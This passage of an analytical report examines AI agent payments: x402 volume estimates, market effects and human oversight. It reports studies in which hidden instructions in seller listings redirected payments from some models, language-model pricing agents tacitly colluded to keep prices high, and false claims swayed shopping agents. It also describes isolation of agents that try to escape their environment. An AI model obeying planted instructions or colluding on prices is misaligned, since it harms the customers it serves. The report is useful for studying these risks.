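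Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which also uses Artemis data, puts x402's total at $15.0 million in 109.6 million payments by 21 April, after removing wash trades and tests. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals give an average of about 14 cents. The typical payment may well be a fraction of a cent, with a few large ones raising the average. Visa and Artemis later raised the total to $19 million and found that about 4,000 wallets accounted for around 90 percent of it, according to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*.

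Artemis keeps the details of its filter secret so that operators can't design around it, but this also means no one else can check the filter. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that between November 2025 and February 2026 the filter classed an average of 64 percent of payments as "gamed", and 90 percent on the worst day.

The estimates cover different periods, so it helps to convert them to monthly averages.

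| Source | What the estimate includes | Average per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base payments not proved fictitious | $2.2 million |
| Levine | Payments that pass Artemis's filter, in one 30-day period | $1.6 million |
| Hodge | Payments left after his three screens | $1.6 million |
| Visa | Payments that pass Artemis's filter, since May 2025 | $1.3 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Unattributed Base payments to listed sellers | $20,000 |
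| Hodge | Payments apparently from agents | $10,000 to $120,000 |

The four largest figures come from three separate teams but are fairly close, partly because each team removes the most obvious fakes. None of the four tries to separate agents from other users. Hodge estimates that agents alone moved $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026, less than a tenth as much.

Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) gives a much larger figure for August, covering five blockchains. Bitquery counted every USDC transfer that used the kind of signed authorisation that x402 uses, whether or not a known x402 facilitator had submitted it. One contract that moves USDC between blockchains accounted for 88 percent of the money. Its users sent a median of $749 each, so these transfers were not agents buying data.

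Bitquery then looked at payments small enough to come from agents. On Base, one wallet paid one address 13.2 million times in 52 days, or about three times a second. On Polygon, a few hundred wallets sent 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen others. These two flows made up 83 percent of the small payments. The rest, about 2.2 million a month, were spread across thousands of buyers and sellers.

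Bitquery found that a small group of these sellers lasts. Only 4.6 percent of the Base addresses that received fewer than ten payments in July received any in August, compared with 97 percent of those that received at least 1,000. This may be because sellers with real customers stay in business, but fake activity can also last a long time. In Ling and colleagues' data, among payers that remained active beyond a week, 94 percent of the fictitious ones were still active after four weeks, compared with 59 percent of listed sellers' customers.

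The same problem affects Chainalysis's more hopeful findings. Grigera Naón reports that the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. About 90 percent of active wallets received more money within 30 days, up from roughly 71 percent a year earlier. Chainalysis sees this as a sign that developers now use agents for continuing work. It may be right, but operators that pay themselves could produce the same pattern, because they also fund their wallets, spend at once and top them up. One group in Ling and colleagues' study got its money back 16 seconds after funding a payer.

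The refunding figure also covers only wallets that paid on at least two separate days, according to the Turkish news report *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*. This leaves out people who tried x402 once and gave up.

Chainalysis also interprets self-payments differently from Ling and colleagues. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* describes an earlier analysis in which Chainalysis treated a wallet's first payments to itself as a test of the system. The analysis found that wallets had become four times as likely to go on to pay someone else. A developer might test a wallet this way once or twice, but testing can't explain millions of self-payments from each of three wallets.

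In the same analysis, payments of $1 or more made up 95 percent of the value on Base, but by October more than 87 percent of payments had been below ten cents. Rapid growth in either the number of payments or their total value could come from a handful of wallets.

### Which currency they use

Hodge measured x402 payments in all currencies and found that 99.6 percent of their value, $52.47 million out of $52.68 million, was in USDC. Ling and colleagues can't confirm this share because they looked only for USDC transfers. Hodge's result is good evidence that one company's stablecoin dominates on the three blockchains he studied. His data include manufactured payments as well as real ones, but nearly every seller in the catalogue he examined also asks for USDC.

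His data leave out some payments. Adrian reports in *x402-Zahlungen* that on 3 October, a dashboard run by the infrastructure company t54 showed nearly 12 million x402 payments on the XRP Ledger. Buyers on this blockchain can pay in the XRP token or in a stablecoin from the company Ripple. The dashboard's count doesn't include the payments' value, but at one cent each, they would be worth about $120,000 and would barely change USDC's share.

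The count from t54 also calls for caution. In Ling and colleagues' data, t54 belongs to a group that made 29.5 million payments on Base, and fewer than 1 percent of them went to anyone outside the group. The payments on the XRP Ledger may be different, but a count from t54's own dashboard can't show that they are.

### Payments that never reach a blockchain

All these studies measure x402 or blockchain payments more generally, but most agents in commercial use have other ways to pay. Firecrawl and the other companies Levine names also accept cards. An agent may use a card its principal has supplied, draw on a prepaid account, or add to a bill the company pays monthly. A thousand calls at one cent each could appear on the blockchain as 1,000 payments, one payment, or none, depending on how the seller collects the $10.

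| What happens | Blockchain payments |
|---|---|
| The agent pays for each call by x402 | 1,000 |
| The agent signs vouchers and the seller claims them together | 2, including the deposit |
| The company pays by card, prepaid account or invoice | 0 |
| Nobody buys anything, and an operator pays its own wallets one cent at a time | 1,000 |

The count of blockchain payments can therefore fall while agents spend more, if buyers and sellers move to cheaper combined billing. Data on the newer payment protocols has a similar gap. In the weeks after its launch in March 2026, MPP settled about $25,000 in roughly 115,000 transactions, according to Visa. MPP also supports payments that don't use a blockchain, which Dune's public dataset, *Agentic Payments*, leaves out.

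Card companies could supply much of the missing data, but they have published little. Flagship Advisory Partners (2026), a payments consultancy, wrote in January that no data on agent payments were available. It believed the amounts were still tiny because few shoppers reached online shops through AI tools. That is a reasonable guide to consumer purchases but a poor one to what companies' agents spend on computing or software. BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?* reports that Circle, like Visa, expects cards to carry the purchases consumers ask agents to make. If so, counts of blockchain payments will miss most agent shopping, however common it becomes.

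Hodge's monthly figure covers only the agents he could identify on three blockchains, so it could leave out a lot of spending. Luna, the agent that managed Andon Labs' shop, used a company credit card, and its budget shrank by close to $8,000 a month, which is about the same as Hodge's figure for all those agents.

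## What it would do to markets

Agents have so far spent too little to visibly change prices or competition. Evidence about how much greater spending would affect markets comes from economic theory, simulations and a few small experiments. The effects depend partly on who owns the systems that agents trade on and how agents behave as buyers and sellers.

### Three kinds of ownership

Suppose thousands of agents buy data through a marketplace. One company could own it, as Amazon owns its shop. Many firms could run competing marketplaces on an open standard, as many firms provide email. Or the agents could control the marketplace themselves, holding its keys and funds so that no person could change its rules alone.

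| | Company-owned | Open standard | Agent-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the fees | The owner | Each firm, under pressure from rivals | The agents, by vote or in code |
| Who can enter | Buyers and sellers the owner admits | Anyone who follows the standard, though a firm may still refuse them | Anyone the agents or their code admit, perhaps including agents with no principal |
| Cost of leaving | High if ratings and customers stay behind | Low between firms, high for the standard itself | Low if money and reputation can move, high if they exist only in that market |
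| Who keeps the gains | Mostly the owner, once users depend on it | Users, and firms with something rivals can't copy | Users and computing suppliers if markets compete, otherwise the agents in control |

A company that owns a marketplace may charge low fees while it is attracting users and raise them once leaving has become hard. A seller with five years of customer ratings might pay a higher fee rather than start again elsewhere with none. An open standard would protect this seller only if it covered ratings as well as payments.

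The last column is guesswork, because no large agent-controlled market exists. If agents could easily copy the marketplace, competition would push its fees down towards its running costs. The five blogging agents in the earlier example spent their entire $1,000 a week on running costs, so all their revenue went to suppliers, who owned none of the blogs. If the marketplace were hard to copy, the agents in control could charge as much as a company would.

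### A cap on what suppliers can charge

A customer that can rebuild a service won't pay just any price for it. By the make-or-buy rule, an agent that expects to use a service *n* times saves money by building its own version once the price per use rises above

m + F/n

where F is the cost of building it and m is the cost of running it once. This is roughly the most a supplier can charge that customer for long.

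In the document example, a tool that extracts text costs $20 to build and a tenth of a cent to run. The cap depends on how many documents a customer handles in a year.

| Customer | Documents a year | Highest price if building costs $20 | Highest price if building costs $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law office | 2,600 | 0.87 cents | 0.18 cents |
| Search company | 1,825,000 | 0.1011 cents | 0.1001 cents |

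A supplier that charges everyone half a cent will keep the law office and probably lose the search company, so it has reason to offer volume discounts. Cheaper coding mainly helps small customers, because large ones could already build their own tools at little cost per use.

The supplier can still make money, because it builds the tool once for all its customers. With 1,000 such law offices as customers, it could earn up to $19,980 a year above its costs if the tool costs $20 to build, but only $1,998 if the tool costs $2. The price falls even if no customer builds the tool, as long as the supplier knows they could. If one agent built the tool and gave it away, the cap on the supplier's price would fall almost to the running cost.

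The threat that agents will build their own version of a service doesn't limit what its provider can charge when the valuable part isn't code, as with Stripe's agreements with banks or a data centre's chips. An agent could also copy Amazon's website, but Amazon's shoppers would stay with Amazon. In each case, replacing the service would cost far more than writing the software, and an agent may not be able to do it at any price.

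Profits may therefore move from software suppliers to the owners of models, chips and payment networks that many sellers already accept. Suppose a customer pays an agent $1 for a task that uses 20 cents of other companies' software. If the price of that software falls to 2 cents, the saving is 18 cents. The customer gets it if many agents compete for the job. But if all the agents need one model with no close substitute, the model's owner could take the whole saving by raising its price by 18 cents per task.

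Competition also limits this. Anthropic has already cut its price per token, and some customers can switch to cheaper open models. Chip makers can add capacity, though slowly. The owners of scarce resources are likely to gain most when demand grows faster than they and their rivals can expand supply.

### Cheaper deals, and whose agent makes them

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) builds on Coase's point that using a market has costs. AI agents can find sellers, negotiate and write contracts at very low cost, so people might make deals that now aren't worth the trouble. The economists expect AI agents to appear first where people already hire go-betweens, such as estate agents and headhunters.

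Human go-betweens often take a percentage of the sale, partly because good ones are scarce. Software is easy to copy, so Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to have less power to charge. The one exception they see is that people may spend more on computing when the stakes are high, if it helps an agent negotiate better.

Making transactions easier can also make a market worse. An agent can send 500 job applications as easily as five, and each may help the applicant a little, but employers then have to sort through them all and may miss the best candidate. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for such actions or limiting them. They also warn that sellers may get better at hiding the true price. The internet largely failed to make sellers charge similar prices for the same goods, though many economists had expected it to.

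The effect on markets depends heavily on who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues call an agent provided by a shop or platform a "bowling-shoe" agent, after the shoes a bowling alley lends its customers. It works well on that platform and takes no effort to set up, but it may steer the user towards products that pay the platform more. A "bring-your-own" agent works across platforms and is more likely to serve the user's interests, though it may lack access to a platform's data and tools. Andrey Fradkin, one of the paper's five authors, works for Amazon, which doesn't obviously benefit from the warning about platforms.

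A user's own agent is little use if platforms keep it out. LaMontagne reports in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* that in March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity, an AI search company, from using its shopping agent on Amazon. Amazon had alleged that Perplexity entered its site without permission. Peyman Shahidi told LaMontagne that either users' own agents or platforms' agents could win, depending on what access firms grant and regulators protect, and that the result will be hard to reverse.

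Networks of agents can also be open or closed. In an open network, any customer's agent can contact any business's agent, much as any browser can open any website. In a closed network, often called a "walled garden", a company decides which agents can contact each other. The company may remove frauds, insure customers against mistakes and make good businesses easier to find, but it can also charge for admission. When Meta launched free agents for business pages in March 2025, only users of its own platforms could reach them.

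Agents on open networks need ways to find businesses and judge whether to trust them, and a company that provides the best directory could become nearly as powerful as the owner of a closed network. It might sell the top places in its results, for example. To prevent this kind of control, Tim O'Reilly and Ilan Strauss, who study how AI markets are designed, argue in their foreword to Rodriguez's *The Salesforce of agents won't be Salesforce* that identity, delegation and payment limits should be shared standards before they become competing products.

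### Who keeps the savings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports on a market in which Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. Each agent had $100 to spend and bought and sold without asking its owner. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

Anthropic also ran three versions for research only. In two of these, it randomly assigned each employee either Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. Across all four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12, but employees barely noticed them. Of the 28 who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku.

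A better price for the seller is a worse one for the buyer, so if both sides upgrade to Opus, much of the advantage disappears while both pay for the stronger model. But Opus users also completed about two more deals each, which may have benefited both sides. Anthropic sells Opus, so it has an interest in showing that the model is worth paying for.

Sellers can also change their prices when buyers get help from AI assistants. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated 30 car rental markets, each with 200 renters and six sellers. Language models played the renters, their assistants and the sellers. The contracts included a refuelling charge and an extra package that the renter paid for unless someone cancelled it online in time. Half the renters received an assistant that could cancel the package.

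When sellers couldn't change their terms, the assistants saved renters $13.70 a day. When sellers could adapt, they raised the daily rate by $4.40 and cut the fees, and the saving fell to $8.70. Of that $8.70, $3.70 came from renters getting a car at all, since those without an assistant sometimes failed to book one and had to take taxis.

Economic theory suggested that people without assistants would pay more as a result, because they face the higher daily rate and still forget to cancel. A forecast based on the models' measured behavior put the extra cost at $3.60 a day. In the simulation, their spending rose by only about 40 cents, partly because sellers had cut the fees for everyone. That increase is too small to distinguish from zero.

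Real people may do worse than the simulated renters, who opened the fine print on 82.5 percent of days. Studies of real shoppers find that between 0.1 and 1 percent open a licence agreement. Sellers in the simulation also couldn't tell who had an assistant. If they could, they might keep the high fees for people without one.

### A market of 400 agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when both buyers and sellers use agents. The researchers, nearly all at Microsoft, built a simulated market with 100 customers and 300 businesses, and a smaller one with 33 customers and 99 businesses. The customers wanted either a Mexican meal or a contractor. Their agents could search for businesses, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

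Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as tacos and free parking. An order was worth twice the average price of the items if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. For example, if the items cost $12 on average, a customer who paid $10 gained $14 if the order met every requirement and lost $10 if free parking was missing.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the search tool gave each agent the three best matches. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, but most of the leading models still did better than a buyer who simply picked the cheapest business with the right items.

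In the restaurant market, customers' total gain fell when the researchers raised the number of search results from three to 100. The drop was 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

The agents also usually accepted the first offer they received, between 60 and 100 percent of the time depending on the model and market, and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In a market like this, a restaurant would gain more from faster computers than from better food or lower prices.

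These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. Even if they don't, the market's rules could remove most of the problem. A marketplace could hold all offers for a minute and deliver them together in random order, so that replying faster gave no advantage. A company could add this rule to its own marketplace, but the members of an open network would have to agree on it.

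Some businesses in the experiment tried to cheat by claiming false awards or hiding instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Almost none of this worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but hidden instructions often redirected every payment from GPT-4o and two small open models. A customer with a weak agent could therefore lose far more than the few dollars at stake in Anthropic's office market.

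### Sellers that keep prices high

When two shops sell similar goods, each can gain customers by undercutting the other. But if the other shop cuts its prices too, both make less profit. Sellers that foresee this may keep prices high without discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion.

Suppose each of two sellers earns $10 a day when they compete and $14 when both keep prices high. A seller that undercuts the other earns $20 for one day, then $10 a day for good. It gains $6 once and loses $4 on every later day. If it values a dollar tomorrow at *δ* dollars today, keeping prices high pays when

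*δ* ≥ (20 − 14) ÷ (20 − 10) = 0.6

A patient seller, with a *δ* close to 1, will therefore hold its price. An agent that cares only about today's profit will undercut.

In simulations, older pricing programs could learn to collude, but they often needed long training and competitors could exploit them (*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, 2026). Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer first tested them for collusion in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Their agents set prices over repeated rounds, with a record of past prices and an instruction to seek profit. Prices settled above the competitive level, and rewording the instructions changed how high they went but didn't bring them down to that level.

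Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, asked whether collusion between AI agents would last in a market where sellers differ. They used DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and set each agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to look when maximising profit.

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
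| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| A patient agent and an older type of learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion was weaker when sellers had different aims or information, and it almost disappeared with five sellers. But mixing models of different sizes had little effect, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller even raised prices, although the agents took longer to settle. A market could therefore contain several different models and still have high prices.

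The newest replication, *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), uses a harder case, in which the goods are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most older learning programs end up pricing close to cost in this market. Language model agents kept prices above the competitive level when they saw every past price, including their rival's, and set a new price each round. When they saw only summaries of their own results and changed their pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds, prices fell nearly to cost.

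Bichler and colleagues then changed one feature at a time in a second market, where the goods differed slightly. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history lowered prices most, while the format in which the agent gave its price had little effect. Results varied a lot between runs, so the size of each effect is uncertain. But a regulator that inspected only the model and its instructions could miss what keeps prices high.

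Sellers in a real online market would struggle to hide their prices from rivals, because customers need to see them. If shoppers' agents can compare every seller's price each second, so can the sellers' agents. Visible prices help buyers find bargains, but they may also help sellers avoid lowering their prices.

Agents may also keep prices high in other ways. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language models running firms divided up products among themselves without communicating. It also cites work in which a platform and its sellers separately learned to exploit the weaknesses of shoppers' agents. Adding more sellers would do less to solve this second problem, because they all depend on the same platform.

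All these experiments use simple markets with a few sellers and fixed costs. In real markets, high prices may attract new firms and lead customers to buy less or build their own version, which would limit how long those prices last. Open standards would help by making it easier for more sellers to enter, since collusion nearly disappeared with five sellers in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues.

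### Open standards with dominant firms

An open standard doesn't guarantee many suppliers. Anyone may use x402, but most of its payments so far have relied on Circle's USDC and Coinbase's facilitator. However, many of those payments were probably not purchases.

The two companies have different amounts of power. A facilitator is mostly software, so the price cap applies to it. If a large seller's agent built a reliable facilitator for $200, the seller would recover that money after about 700,000 payments, at Coinbase's standard charge and November's network fees. So Coinbase has little room to raise its fee for large sellers, although a facilitator that screens for sanctions would cost more to run.

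Sellers need a payment through Coinbase's system to appear in the Bazaar, which also gives Coinbase an advantage that doesn't depend on its code. A seller that uses another facilitator from the start may save on fees but lose a way for customers to find it.

Circle is harder to replace, because a rival token needs dollars in reserve, a way to pay those dollars out and sellers that accept the token. An issuer normally keeps the interest on its reserves. At 4 percent, for example, $1 million in agents' wallets would earn the issuer $40,000 a year, while the agents would earn nothing. Agents hold too little money for the interest to matter much today, but it could become a large source of profit if their spending grew.

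Cheap conversion between stablecoins would help Circle's rivals, because an x402 seller could accept any stablecoin and convert it to the one it preferred. This would do more to make leaving Circle easier than another open payment protocol whose users still settled in USDC, Circle's stablecoin.

### Many agents, one decision

Davidovic and Tourpe describe the danger of similar agents all moving money at once. This danger depends on how many different models the agents use. Suppose 1,000 agents each keep $1,000 with a payment company, and each has a one percent chance on any day of misreading the news and withdrawing its money. The company holds enough cash to repay 300 of them at once.

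| How the agents decide | Withdrawals on a typical day | Chance of running out of cash on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | About 10 | Almost zero |
| All on one model, and all alike | None | 1 in 100 |
| On five unrelated models, with 200 agents each | None | About 1 in 1,000 |

Using different models makes small runs more common and disastrous ones rarer. Withdrawals average ten a day in every case, but with one model they all come on the same day. With five models, 200 agents withdraw together on about one day in 20, which the company can survive.

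Real models are less independent than in this example, because companies train them on much of the same text. Their shared preference for Stripe in Ong and Vikati's tests is one sign of this. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that models tend to recommend a well-known brand over an invented one with identical specifications. If many shoppers' agents share this preference, a new firm could sell almost nothing even if its product matched the well-known brand's.

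In the same experiment, adding false signs of quality to the invented brand's description, such as clinical trials or customer reviews, overcame the preference for the known brand 50 to 73 percent of the time. With Claude, moderate claims of authority worked in 55 percent of trials and aggressive ones in only 8.8 percent. A seller that finds wording that works on one model can use it on every agent that runs on that model.

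Agents act quickly, so people may have no time to step in when something fails. If a popular model became unavailable, thousands of agents might switch to the same substitute within seconds and overload it. An error at a large stablecoin issuer could stop the agents that rely on its currency, even if they ran on different models.

Regulators could limit how many agents in one market run on the same model, which might also weaken collusion. But a small firm would have to use a worse model if the best one had reached its limit. Pauses in trading would be easier to introduce, but they could delay payments, and Davidovic and Tourpe warn that a payment held up for human approval can leave somebody else short of money.

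### What changes if agents build

Most of these effects could arrive well before agents have their own infrastructure, because they require agents only to trade. Sellers' agents could keep prices high on Amazon, and buyers' agents could accept the first offer there. A sudden run could start among agents that pay through Visa. USDC became dominant because sellers and developers adopted it, without agents building anything.

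The price cap depends on agents being able to build software, whether or not they own it. A law office, for example, could own a document tool that a coding agent wrote for it. Even if humans keep control of agent-written software, customers can get lower prices, and the owners of models and chips can take part of the saving.

If agents controlled their own computing and payment infrastructure, this would mainly change who can take part in markets and who keeps the money. An agent that acts for no person or company could sell even if every company kept it out of its markets. No person would have a claim on the agent's profits unless its creator had arranged one. Profits may be small where copies of an agent compete, but an agent that controlled something hard to copy, such as a marketplace with loyal customers, could keep making profits for years.

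Agents that build their own tools could also spread errors in a new way. If 1,000 agents ask the same model to write a payment tool, many of the tools may contain the same flaw. Each tool would need its own repair, whereas a company that runs a shared service can fix a flaw once for everyone. Until the tools were repaired, an attacker who found the flaw in one could try to exploit it in the others.

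## What it would do to human oversight

Human oversight depends on four abilities: seeing what agents do, knowing who is responsible, stopping an action, and repairing harm. People would need all four if 1,000 agents each made bad payments because their payment tools had the same flaw. The same people don't always hold all four. Anyone can watch USDC payments on the Base blockchain, for example, but only a few companies can stop one. Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze an address without knowing who controls it.

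### The four abilities in each layer

Companies and principals now hold most of these abilities, because agents mostly work through their accounts and machines.

| Layer | Who can see | Who knows who is responsible | Who can stop an action | Who can repair harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Cloud companies and model providers, from usage records | The same companies, from the billing account | The host, the model provider or the principal | The principal, by restoring saved data |
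| Identity | The service the agent logs in to | The company that issued the login | The issuer or the principal, by revoking the login | The issuer, by replacing a stolen login |
| Payment | Banks and card networks, or anyone on a public blockchain | Banks and wallet companies that checked the customer | Banks, wallet companies, facilitators and stablecoin issuers | Banks and sellers, through disputes and refunds |
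| Coordination | The marketplace, or the company running each agent | The marketplace, if it checks its members | The marketplace, by removing a member | The marketplace, by cancelling a deal or compensating the victim |

When agents only write a system, its owner keeps these powers but may understand the system less well. A company can read the logs of a billing system that an agent wrote, provided the agent made it log the right things. If nobody on the staff knows the code, the company may need another agent to find a fault.

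When agents also operate the system, people can still intervene but tend to do so late. A marketplace's directors can remove a dishonest seller, but agents may have approved thousands of its sales before a director reads a complaint.

Overseers lose more when agents control the infrastructure, and what they lose differs by layer. In computing, a host can still switch off its own machine, but no customer can tell it where else the agent is running. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety platform from the chip maker Nvidia that confines each agent to a sealed environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave. This is a strong way to stop an agent, but the machine's owner has to install it.

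If nobody can revoke an agent's identifier, it stays valid even after the agent commits fraud. Services can refuse to deal with that identifier, but the agent can register another. The principal also loses the power to set a spending limit or refuse to sign a payment, so only outsiders such as the stablecoin issuer can still restrict the agent's payments.

People may lose the most oversight at the coordination layer. If agents control a marketplace, a cheated customer has to rely on the marketplace's code or persuade the agents to pay compensation. People may also find it harder to follow the agents' messages to each other. Agora's protocol documents are in plain text, but an investigator might need a language model to read messages in the compact symbolic languages that models have designed for themselves.

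### One bad payment, three ways to pay

A customer tells an agent to book a holiday flat for up to $1,000. The agent finds a fake listing and pays $900 to a fraudster. The payment is within the customer's limit, so a spending cap doesn't prevent it.

If the agent pays by credit card, the bank or card network may spot the fraud and decline the payment. Even if they miss it, the bank knows who the customer is, and the company that processes the fraudster's card payments should know who the fraudster is. Visa also requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction and keep records, according to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*.

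American credit card rules probably treat the payment as authorised, because the customer gave the agent authority to book. But the customer can still dispute a purchase that never arrived, and the loss then usually falls on the merchant. If the fraudster has disappeared, the card processor may have to pay.

Other bank payments give the customer less protection. American rules presume that a consumer authorised a transfer from their account if they gave the agent their credentials, even if the agent exceeded its instructions. A bank can generally hold a business customer to a payment order if the bank followed an agreed security procedure in good faith.

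If the agent pays in USDC, the money reaches the fraudster's address within seconds. The customer can see it but can't take it back. Circle can freeze the address, but that helps only if the money is still there. The fraudster can exchange the tokens for something else in minutes, well before a court issues an order, which may take days.

Freezing the money doesn't return it, either. The GENIUS Act, the U.S. law on stablecoins (*119th Congress Public Law 27*), defines a "lawful order" as one that requires an issuer to seize, freeze, burn (destroy) or prevent the transfer of its tokens. An issuer could in principle burn the fraudster's tokens and issue new ones to the customer, but the customer would first have to get a court or federal agency to act over $900.

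The third possibility is a currency with no issuer, such as Bitcoin or a token that agents created without keeping an administrative key. The public record may be just as good, but no company can freeze the money. If someone can find the fraudster, a judge could order them to repay it.

A blockchain's users could agree to change its history or rules, but they very rarely do. Hu and Fangting give the example of The DAO, an Ethereum investment fund that went wrong in 2016. Stopping that one contract took a disputed change to the whole network, which nobody would attempt over something as small as a holiday flat.

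An exchange could still refuse to turn the fraudster's tokens into dollars. This works less well if many agents accept the tokens, because the fraudster could spend them on computing or data without an exchange.

This customer discovers the fraud on arriving and finding that the flat doesn't exist, but an agent that pays another agent for bad data may never notice. Even if it does, the second agent may already have spent the money with a third. Visa says there is no settled way to reverse a payment that goes wrong in a chain of agents.

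### What a public ledger shows

Public blockchains address part of this problem, as their supporters argue. Anyone can inspect the record of an agent's payments on a blockchain, while a card company's records are private. Hodge compares x402 with AP2, ACP and MPP and finds that only x402's full volume is directly visible on a blockchain. Outside researchers could therefore find the wallets that were paying themselves. To find the same pattern in card payments, they would have needed the card companies' permission or a court order.

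An agent-controlled market on a public blockchain could therefore be easier to inspect than a company's private one. An analyst can see every payment on the blockchain without knowing who the customer is, but the blockchain doesn't show what the principal asked for or why the agent chose that seller. A bank may know its customer but see only the payments that pass through it.

How much overseers can see also depends on how people design the system. Agents may prefer a confidential token, if only to hide their costs from competitors. Combined billing keeps individual purchases off the public record.

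Even complete records are of little use if the checks test for the wrong thing. Hodge notes that agent payments fall below nearly every limit on value and above nearly every limit on number. A bank might, for example, review any payment over $1,000 and any account that makes more than 200 payments a day. A thief who takes $800 in 40,000 payments of two cents would stay under the first limit. The thief would exceed the second, but so would a legitimate agent that buys 1,000 data queries a day, so the bank would have to investigate both or raise the limit.

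The bank would catch this thief if it added up all payments to the same recipient over a week. But the thief could send a dollar to each of 800 wallets, and the bank would have to show that one person controls them.

### Safeguards outside the agent

Developers can train their own agents to behave well but not other people's, so *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes safeguards outside the agent. The paper compares training an agent to teaching a person to drive, and its proposals to traffic lights and speed cameras. It uses "infrastructure" more narrowly than usual, excluding the computing that agents run on.

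The first group of proposals is about attribution, or connecting an action to whoever is responsible for it. "Identity binding" means linking an agent to the confirmed identity of a person or company. The identity needn't be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it for a legal case, as internet providers do with their customers' details.

An agent ID would identify one running instance of an agent, because two customers may use the same model for different purposes. If the instance split a harmful job among sub-agents, the ID could link them all to that instance. An ID could also carry certificates stating, for example, which tools the agent can use or how much it may do without approval.

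A certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

The second group of proposals would shape how agents deal with others. A shop could give agents a separate channel, which it could close if malicious instructions were spreading from agent to agent, while still serving people. An "oversight layer" would detect risky actions and let a person, or a trusted automated system, step in. Commitment devices, such as an escrow account, would hold agents to their agreements. Escrow could have saved the customer's $900 by releasing it only after somebody confirmed that the flat existed.

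Oversight layers work less well if people get so many warnings that they stop reading them. Companies may also have reasons not to offer good controls. Chan and colleagues note that social media companies haven't given users fine control over sensational content, which keeps people on their sites. An AI company that earns money from its agents' purchases might be similarly slow to help users restrict those purchases.

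Finally, Chan and colleagues propose ways to report and undo harm. Agents could report other agents, which would help with those that run on private machines, where no company monitors them. But agents could also flood the system with convincing false reports. "Rollbacks" would reverse an agent's actions where possible. If rollbacks were free, users might supervise their agents less carefully, so Chan and colleagues suggest charging an insurance premium or making the user bear part of the loss.

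Companies have since adopted parts of this plan, though not necessarily because of the paper.

| Proposal | In use by late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Visa registers companies that offer agent payments, and AP2 links a purchase to a user's instruction | An agent with its own wallet can pay without either |
| Certification | Visa lists agents and merchants it has verified | A certificate from one company may mean little elsewhere |
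| Agent IDs | Microsoft's Entra Agent ID manages agents inside companies, and ERC-8004 registers them on blockchains | Most participants in agent payments don't use a public registry |
| Agent channels | MCP and x402 give agents their own ways to use services | Agents can still use websites made for people |
| Oversight layers | Amazon enforces spending limits, and Nvidia's platform can isolate an agent | The developer or machine owner has to choose them |
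| Communication between agents | A2A is already in commercial use | It doesn't establish who is legally responsible |
| Commitment devices | Smart contracts can hold a payment | They can't confirm that a flat exists |
| Incident reporting | Companies disclose some incidents themselves | The systems Chan and colleagues found in 2025 took reports only from people |
| Rollbacks | Card customers can dispute a purchase, and Stripe's sellers can issue refunds | A stablecoin payment is irreversible |

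Companies have mostly adopted the safeguards that help them sell to agents or attract cautious customers. Progress has been slower on rollbacks, which Chan and colleagues expected sellers to resist because rollbacks make income less predictable. Many of the safeguards also work only if an agent has a principal who agrees to use them.

Investigators might still trace some agents that nobody has registered. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes that an investigator place distinctive content where the agent will read it, so that the company supplying the agent can search its records for that content and find the account responsible. The method detected agents almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade it, and a more robust version remained effective against attackers. It should work well for agents that rent a model from a large company, but it has no obvious use for agents that run their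 own copy of an open model, because no supplier has the records.

### Who answers for an agent's acts

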